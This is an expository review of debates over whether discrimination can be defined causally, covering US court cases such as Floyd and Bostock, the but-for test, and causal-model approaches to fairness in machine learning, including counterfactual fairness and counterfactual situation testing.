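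In *United States v. Johnson* (2015), the Justice Department accused the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, of targeting Latino drivers. Judge Schroeder ruled for the sheriff. One of the department's experts had hired two observers to sit in parked cars, count traffic violations and note which drivers looked Hispanic. The judge excluded this study because the observers had used no stated standard for who was Hispanic. Another expert analyzed 20,059 traffic-stop forms to see whether deputies cited or arrested Latino drivers more often after stopping them. The judge objected that the drivers being compared were not similarly situated, since the forms did not record factors such as the seriousness of each driver's conduct.

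*Floyd v. City of New York* (2013) concerned police stops and frisks of pedestrians. The plaintiffs' expert, Jeffrey Fagan, compared neighborhoods instead of individuals. He adjusted for crime complaints and for factors such as unemployment and vacant housing, which the police had probably never consulted. Areas with more Black and Hispanic residents still had more stops. The court accepted that racial composition predicted stops better than the known crime rate did, and the plaintiffs won. They also had evidence about the police department as an organization, such as its use of stop counts to evaluate officers and precinct commanders. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the statistical argument would have worked in a more segregated city, where few Black neighborhoods might resemble any white neighborhood closely enough for comparison.

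Federal agents in Chicago had caught the defendants in *United States v. Brown* (2018) in stings that recruited people to rob a nonexistent drug stash house. Fagan, now working for the defense, matched people on many characteristics to imitate an experiment that assigned race at random. The government's expert, Max Schanzenbach, answered that a fair comparison had to account for all the underlying differences between the groups, including their willingness to take part in such a robbery. The court held that the defendants had not identified a sufficiently similar group of white potential targets and had proved neither discriminatory effect nor intent. The judge nevertheless wrote that it was time for these stings to end.

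The disparity looks larger or smaller depending on the comparison. According to *United States v. Davis* (2015), an earlier Chicago appeal, 75 of the 94 defendants in twenty such stings, or 80 percent, were Black. About a third of Chicago's residents were Black at the time, so the gap seems enormous. But Schanzenbach reported that 75 percent of people arrested for home invasion with a firearm were Black, and compared with that figure the gap nearly disappears. Anyone who prefers the arrest figures must think it fair for agents to target racial groups in proportion to their arrest records. Kohler-Hausmann, who discloses that she submitted an expert report in a similar New York case, says that courts make such judgments about fairness without admitting it. She also finds them inconsistent, because many courts use group crime rates to explain away a racial disparity, yet many courts also held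 that the public's view of crack as a "black drug" was irrelevant to whether its much harsher sentences were intentionally discriminatory.

The three cases do not support her equally well. In *Johnson*, the problem was not entirely due to the counterfactual causal model, because Greiner and Rubin warn against holding fixed what an officer records after seeing the driver. In *Floyd*, this kind of reasoning helped the plaintiffs. *Brown* is her best case, since both experts accepted the model but disagreed about what to hold fixed, and could not use the model to resolve that disagreement.

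### The but-for test

In 2020 the Supreme Court adopted a version of the same test in *Comcast*, which was about race in contracts, and *Bostock*, which was about employers who fired workers for being gay or transgender. Plaintiffs must show that they would not have suffered the harm but for their race or sex. In *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022) argue that courts cannot use this test to determine what discrimination is.

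They point out that two justices in *Bostock* applied it to the same gay man and got opposite answers:

| | What stays the same | Who he is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Gorsuch, for the majority | Attraction to men | A straight woman | She keeps her job, so sex was a cause |
| Justice Alito, dissenting | Attraction to one's own sex | A gay woman | She loses her job too, so sex was not a cause |

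Both justices imagine changing the man's sex, and nothing in the idea of causation determines which of them has chosen the right comparison.

The Court took the but-for test from accident law, where legal duties determine what courts compare the defendant's conduct with. Suppose a driver going 65 miles an hour in a 25 zone hits a child. If the driver had been going 25 instead, the child probably would not have been hurt, but at 70 the child certainly would have been. Courts use 25 because that was the legal limit. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann want discrimination law to work the same way. A court would first decide whether the employer had done something discriminatory, and then ask whether the worker would have suffered the loss without it.

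Their reading of *Bostock* is persuasive, but the two justices' methods do not always conflict. If an employer turns down a qualified woman for a mechanic's job that he would have given to an equally qualified man, sex counts as a cause under both methods. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann would say that such cases seem easy because nearly everyone agrees that women should be able to work as mechanics. If so, the but-for test is still useful wherever people agree about what is fair.

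### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. Kohler-Hausmann rejects the common explanation that race causes the outcome in the first case, while something merely correlated with race causes it in the second. On her strong constructivism, that "something" may be part of what race is. In her example, a state preschool program admits only children who have never worn pink, a criterion that is neutral between boys and girls only if gender is nothing more than anatomy.

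She does not think that appealing to intent justifies the distinction, since an "intent to discriminate" presupposes that we know what discrimination is. A lawyer could avoid that circularity by defining disparate treatment as the deliberate use of a racial or sexual classification. "No women need apply" would then be disparate treatment, and a minimum height of five feet eight would not, unless the employer chose it to keep women out. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann respond that some deliberate classifications, such as separate bathrooms, are not discrimination even in the view of the dissenting justices in *Bostock*. This shows that a deliberate classification need not be wrongful, but we can still distinguish deliberate from accidental exclusion. Kohler-Hausmann allows that the law may have other reasons to treat the two differently.

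That line matters in two legal disputes in late 2026. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) describes a June opinion in which the Justice Department challenged disparate-impact liability in employment, though private plaintiffs can still sue. In October, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a neutral policy intentionally discriminates (Balingit, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026).

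### A definition without a test

To apply Kohler-Hausmann's definition, a judge would need a theory of what race is and a theory of what fairness requires. Kohler-Hausmann calls these theories "black boxes" and leaves both unfilled, saying that filling them would take another paper or a book. A natural objection is that she takes away a test that courts can use without offering a replacement.

Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann go a little further and suggest asking whether an act draws on or reinforces harmful social meanings or a group's subordinate position. They conclude that firing someone for being gay is sex discrimination by that standard, because it punishes people for breaking sexist rules about whom men and women may sleep with. But a judge who saw nothing wrong with those rules could apply the same standard and rule for the employer. The 2019 definition is just as open to interpretation.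 A judge who finds every use of race objectionable could apply it against affirmative action, which is surely not what Kohler-Hausmann intends.

She replies that courts already rely on theories of race and fairness without stating them. In *Brown*, somebody had to decide whether willingness to commit a robbery belonged in the comparison, and no statistical technique could settle that question. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the present tests are neutral. It is less convincing as a defense of her own proposal, because judges who state their moral views openly may still disagree, and with a fixed list of factors, employers and police departments at least know what a court will look at. Still, a judge who had to defend such a list would have to explain why, for example, a driver's attitude toward the officer is a fair reason to arrest one driver and let another go, rather than simply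 call the drivers differently situated.

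## Since 2020: attempts to keep a causal model of discrimination

Computer scientists who use a causal model to test algorithms for discrimination must list its variables and specify how each one depends on the others. They therefore have to state which facts about a person are separate from race, which a judge can leave vague. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, used this requirement to restate the 2019 argument in more technical terms. They wrote mostly about sex but meant the argument to cover race too. Several later authors have accepted part of the argument and tried to keep a causal model anyway.

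### Modularity

The main example in the 2020 paper is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women. Within departments, however, women did about as well as men and sometimes slightly better. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents the case with three variables, sex ($S$), department ($D$) and admission ($A$):

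$$D = f(S), \qquad A = g(S, D)$$

An applicant's sex influences her choice of department, and both influence whether she gets in. To find the direct effect of sex, which Pearl equates with intentional discrimination, a researcher can suppose that everyone applies to the math department and then change only the sex reported on the forms.

This calculation requires modularity, which means that a researcher can change each variable in the model without directly changing the others. A change in $S$ may still alter $D$ through the first equation, but the researcher can prevent this by holding $D$ fixed. She could not do so if sex and choice of department were partly the same thing.

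Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society is that people think of math as a subject for men. The model assumes that we could break this connection without changing what sex or math means.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the point with religion. It would be odd to ask whether believing in the pope's infallibility causes someone to be Catholic or results from it, since the doctrine is part of what Catholicism is. They admit that an individual Catholic may reject the doctrine, and that one could describe such a person to an employer and see how the employer responds. But if all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass for Saturday services at a Jewish temple, Catholicism would be a different religion, and nobody could assume that being Catholic still had its old effects.

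The admission about individual Catholics limits the argument. If a researcher sends a math department two applications that differ in the applicant's sex, we can learn something from the responses about how the department treats women now, while math is still seen as a subject for men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument is stronger when a researcher asks how the department would treat women if as many women as men applied. Sex and math would both mean something different in that world, so we might learn little about discrimination in this one.

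Their criticism also applies to counterfactual fairness, a definition that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction about someone is fair in this sense if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group:

$$\Pr[\hat{Y}_{a}=y \mid x,\ a] = \Pr[\hat{Y}_{a'}=y \mid x,\ a]$$

$\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $a$ is the person's actual race, sex or other protected attribute, and $x$ is everything else on record about the person. The left side is the probability that the prediction is $y$ with the person's actual attribute, and the right side is the probability that it would be $y$ for the same person with a different attribute $a'$.

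Changing the protected attribute also changes everything in the model that depends on it. For example, a woman's male counterpart may have a different salary. The definition therefore avoids the simplest form of the 2019 objection, because it doesn't assume that the rest of her life would have been the same. It still needs modularity, since the model treats her sex as separate from her salary and as a partial cause of it. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, described this kind of causal modeling as the most popular approach to fairness toward individuals. Researchers are still extending it. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025), for example, extends it from single predictions to sets of predictions.

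### Signals of race

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger thinks that both critics and defenders have made simple experiments look more puzzling than they are. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) points out that Bertrand and Mullainathan changed the names on résumés and did not try to change anyone's race. They could learn from this how employers respond to race because employers treat a name as a signal of it.

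That sounds obvious, but it fits awkwardly with Pearl's theory, where to intervene on a variable is to cut it off from its usual causes. A name that a researcher assigns at random carries no information about the applicant, yet the experiment works only because employers think it does. Weinberger's solution is to say that the researcher sets the signal to the value it would have had if the person's race had been different. He calls this a signal manipulation and represents it as a chain:

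$$C \rightarrow S \rightarrow Y$$

$C$ is the category, $S$ the signal and $Y$ the outcome. If race can affect the callback only through the name, changing the name in this way measures the effect of race on the callback. The name has to be a good signal of race, and Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this beforehand with birth records and a survey. They left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which Black parents choose disproportionately often but which respondents did not perceive as Black.

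Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. By social convention, an original sells for far more than a nearly identical forgery. A researcher could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer, but could not turn a forgery into an original. Authenticity is still more than how a painting is listed, and he argues that race can likewise be a social status over and above the signals by which people detect it.

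The idea also covers studies in which nobody deliberately alters a signal. In 2006, Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that police officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. A larger racial disparity in daylight, when officers can see the signal, is evidence that they are responding to race.

Weinberger concedes a good deal to Kohler-Hausmann. An applicant's qualifications also carry information about race, so a researcher who leaves them unchanged is assuming that employers may fairly consider them. Sometimes she would have to change endlessly many signals. After the 2016 presidential debates, a group of academics staged a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much.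 This does not prove that Clinton's sex did her no harm, since people read a smile differently on a man. But if the actor should have smiled less, he should also have changed every other gesture that people read differently in men and women. Weinberger accepts that in such cases the causal question has no clear meaning.

His method therefore works best when the decision-maker knows very little about the candidate, as with a written application. It is much less useful for interviews, where an employer might reject a Black candidate over an "inappropriate" joke that the employer would have forgiven from a white candidate.

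Weinberger still insists that the law needs causal claims. Employers may usually reject someone out of plain dislike, so a court has to be able to tell that apart from rejection because of race. Weinberger seems right about this. Kohler-Hausmann could say that only the employer who rejects someone because of race acts on what race means, but saying that an employer acted on it is already a causal claim.

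A less attractive feature of Weinberger's account is that signals of race should normally be accurate. If an employer rejects a white applicant because he wrongly thinks she is Black, she may not count as a victim of racial discrimination. Weinberger acknowledges that this is controversial and says such cases are not the main concern of researchers and lawmakers. Mossé and colleagues make the more basic objection that, to keep his model modular, Weinberger has to treat schooling, neighborhood and social position as signals of race and never as parts of it, and so gives up strong constructivism.

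### Names, controls and perceived race

Names can signal class as well as race. Birth records list about 80 percent of girls named Bria as Black, and about the same share of girls named Tamika. But when the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis asked people about the names, close to 90 percent associated Tamika with being Black, while fewer than 30 percent did so for Bria. Mothers of girls named Bria are nearly four times as likely as mothers of girls named Tamika to have some college education, so respondents seem to have been reacting partly to class.

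The economist Evan Rose discusses these findings in a review of discrimination research that starts from constructivism. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, a working paper that the *Journal of Economic Literature* published in 2023, accepts Kohler-Hausmann's claim that no experiment, even a hypothetical one, could isolate the effect of race. He places race in the eye of the beholder. A bail judge, for example, observes a defendant's skin color, clothes, speech and criminal record, together called $X$. From these she forms an impression $r(X)$, which runs from 0 for the most "white" to 1 for the most "Black." How much she likes a possible decision $a$ then depends on three things:

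$$U(a,\ r(X),\ X)$$

Rose defines discrimination as acting on $r(X)$. But a criminal record, for example, can affect a bail decision both as a legitimate reason to deny bail and by making the defendant seem "more Black." Researchers cannot separate these two effects using data on decisions without further assumptions about what affects judges and what ought to affect them. Rose therefore keeps a causal definition of discrimination but agrees with Kohler-Hausmann that nobody can apply it without making judgments about society and fairness.

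Rose also finds a new problem with control variables, using a survey that followed young Americans into adulthood. In 2011, when they were in their late twenties and early thirties, the Black members earned roughly 25 percent less than the white members. Controlling for sex, birth year and region reduced the gap to about 20 percent, controlling for education removed roughly half of what remained, and controlling for aptitude scores reduced it further. Economists would usually conclude that much of the gap reflects skills. But the same controls also reduced the difference in skin shade between the two groups by about 5 percent, and they reduced the difference in how often listeners identified someone's speech as Black. As Rose adds controls, he is therefore comparing Black and white workers whom employers may see as less different in race.

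The change in skin shade is small, and how much this matters depends on which cues employers notice. Rose calculates that if they notice speech, controls explain less of the wage gap than economists have thought. The reduction in the gap that Derek Neal and William Johnson reported in a well-known 1996 study would be 40 percent smaller.

### Race as a summary of other traits

Mossé and colleagues want to keep both strong constructivism and a causal definition of discrimination. They propose putting race in one model and the traits that make up race in another, with one model being a simplified version of the other.

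They explain this with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. A detailed model of its behavior distinguishes crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while a simpler one has only red and blue. An alignment is a rule for translating the detailed model into the simpler one, here by turning crimson and scarlet into red, and cyan and turquoise into blue. The alignment is causally consistent if we get the same result whether we change the shade and then translate, or translate first and then change the color. It is consistent for this bird, which stops pecking when we replace any shade of red with any shade of blue. It would not be consistent for a bird that pecked at scarlet things and ignored crimson ones, because the effect of changing something from blue to red would then depend on the shade of red.

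Nobody can make a crimson object blue and keep it crimson, so a single model containing both shade and color would violate modularity. Using one model for shade and another for color avoids this problem. Color is a summary of shade, so we should expect the two to change together.

In the case of race, the detailed model contains things like a person's appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and work history, and an alignment translates combinations of these into a race. A second alignment translates the whole person into what appears on a résumé. Many different people could have sent any given résumé, and most of them will be white if the name is Greg and Black if it is Jamal. If both alignments are causally consistent, it follows that

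$$P[\text{callback} \mid do(\text{Race}_1)] - P[\text{callback} \mid do(\text{Race}_2)]$$
$$= P[\text{callback} \mid do(\text{Résumé}_1)] - P[\text{callback} \mid do(\text{Résumé}_2)]$$

where $do$ means that a researcher sets the variable to that value. Swapping the names would then measure the effect of race, although a name is only one small part of it.

Consistency is a strong assumption, however. Changing "Harvard" to "Howard," a historically Black university, would also change the applicant's likely race, but it might affect callbacks much more or much less than changing Greg to Jamal. Race would then be like red for the bird that ignores crimson. Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate consistency, but they say that whether race meets even that standard is largely an empirical question, and they do not claim to have shown that it does.

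They also agree that researchers must decide which comparisons matter morally. The Jamals who could have sent a particular résumé may be few and unusual, and comparing them with the Gregs is a good test of discrimination only if the two groups deserve the same response. Kohler-Hausmann made much the same point with the example of the high-school diploma. But the two-model approach handles her example of the man and woman in identical skirts better than a single model, in which putting both testers in skirts means treating clothing as separate from gender. With two models, a researcher can accept that clothing is part of gender and still choose the skirts to learn how employers treat men who break the rules about dress.

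Finally, Mossé and colleagues argue that Kohler-Hausmann's constitutive explanations are a second kind of causal explanation. They take an example from a 2020 article she wrote with Robin Dembroff and Elise Sugarman, in which a girl named Oona is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child." One question is whether Oona could watch it if she were an adult, with the different relationship to her parents that adulthood brings. Another is whether she could watch it if childhood itself were different, so that children chose their own television. Applying the same two questions to race, Mossé and colleagues call it attribute discrimination if a person would have fared better as a member of another race, and norm discrimination if she would have fared better had the norms that make up race been different.

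This is a plausible account of part of what Kohler-Hausmann means, since she thinks the norms explain the treatment. She could object, as she did about the wine glass, that a world with different racial norms might not contain race as we know it. Answering the second question is also not enough to identify discrimination. Norms about childhood keep Oona from watching the show, for example, but few people would say her parents have wronged her.

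### Letting other traits change too

In *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), the computer scientists Jose Alvarez and Salvatore Ruggieri used Kohler-Hausmann's criticism to design a test for algorithms. They began with an older method, situation testing. Suppose a woman complains that a bank's algorithm refused her a loan because of her sex. Situation testing compares women and men whose finances resemble hers. Alvarez and Ruggieri object that if women face more obstacles to earning a given salary, these men are not really in her position. They call their alternative "fairness given the difference," a phrase Kohler-Hausmann had used in a panel discussion in 2021.

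Their procedure has four steps:

1. People who know the subject agree on a causal model of how sex affects the traits the bank considers.
2. The researcher uses the model to estimate what the complainant's finances would have been if she were a man.
3. The researcher finds a fixed number of women who resemble the complainant, and the same number of men who resemble her imagined male counterpart.
4. If the bank refused a larger share of the women, the complainant may have suffered discrimination. A statistical test indicates whether the difference could be due to chance.

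They tried this on simulated data for a bank that lends to anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeds $225,000. In the simulation, being a woman lowers a person's salary by $15,000 on average. It also lowers her balance by 30 cents for each dollar of lost salary, and by another $1,200 on average. An invented applicant earns $85,000 and has $26,000 in her account, for a total of $215,000, so the bank refuses her. It also refuses men with the same finances, so the older method doesn't flag the refusal. But her average male counterpart would earn $100,000 and have $31,700 in his account, for a total of $258,500. The bank lends to men like him, so the new method flags her case.

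With fifteen people in each comparison group, the older method flagged 55 women in the simulation and the new one flagged 288, including all 55. In a longer version of the paper, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) reported that the simulation included 1,712 women, and they examined the cases that only the new method had found. In those cases, the bank had refused 99 percent of the men who matched the women's actual finances but only 5 percent of the men who matched their imagined counterparts. These figures are not evidence about real banks, because Alvarez and Ruggieri built the penalty for women into the data.

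The new method can also flag a woman whom the algorithm treats fairly by Kusner and colleagues' definition. For example, the bank might refuse both her and her male counterpart, who just misses the cut-off, but lend to most of the men who resemble him. The 2025 version covers people with more than one protected attribute. It includes evidence that testing for sex and race separately can miss discrimination against people such as nonwhite women.

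Alvarez and Ruggieri say that critics of counterfactuals overlook that a well-specified causal model lets other traits change along with the protected one. This answers the complaint that counterfactuals change race and nothing else, but not the objection about modularity. Their model still treats sex as a separate variable that affects salary. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that lower pay is part of what it means to be a woman in a society that pays women less.

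The $15,000 also raises a moral question. The bank did not set the applicant's salary, and it might reply that she will have to repay the loan from what she actually earns. Alvarez and Ruggieri were considering European law on indirect discrimination, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group. They say there is no single correct causal model for such a case, only a view of the problem that the people involved have agreed on. Those people would have to decide how much of the disadvantage a fair lender should correct for, and Kohler-Hausmann argues that they cannot settle this with a causal model.
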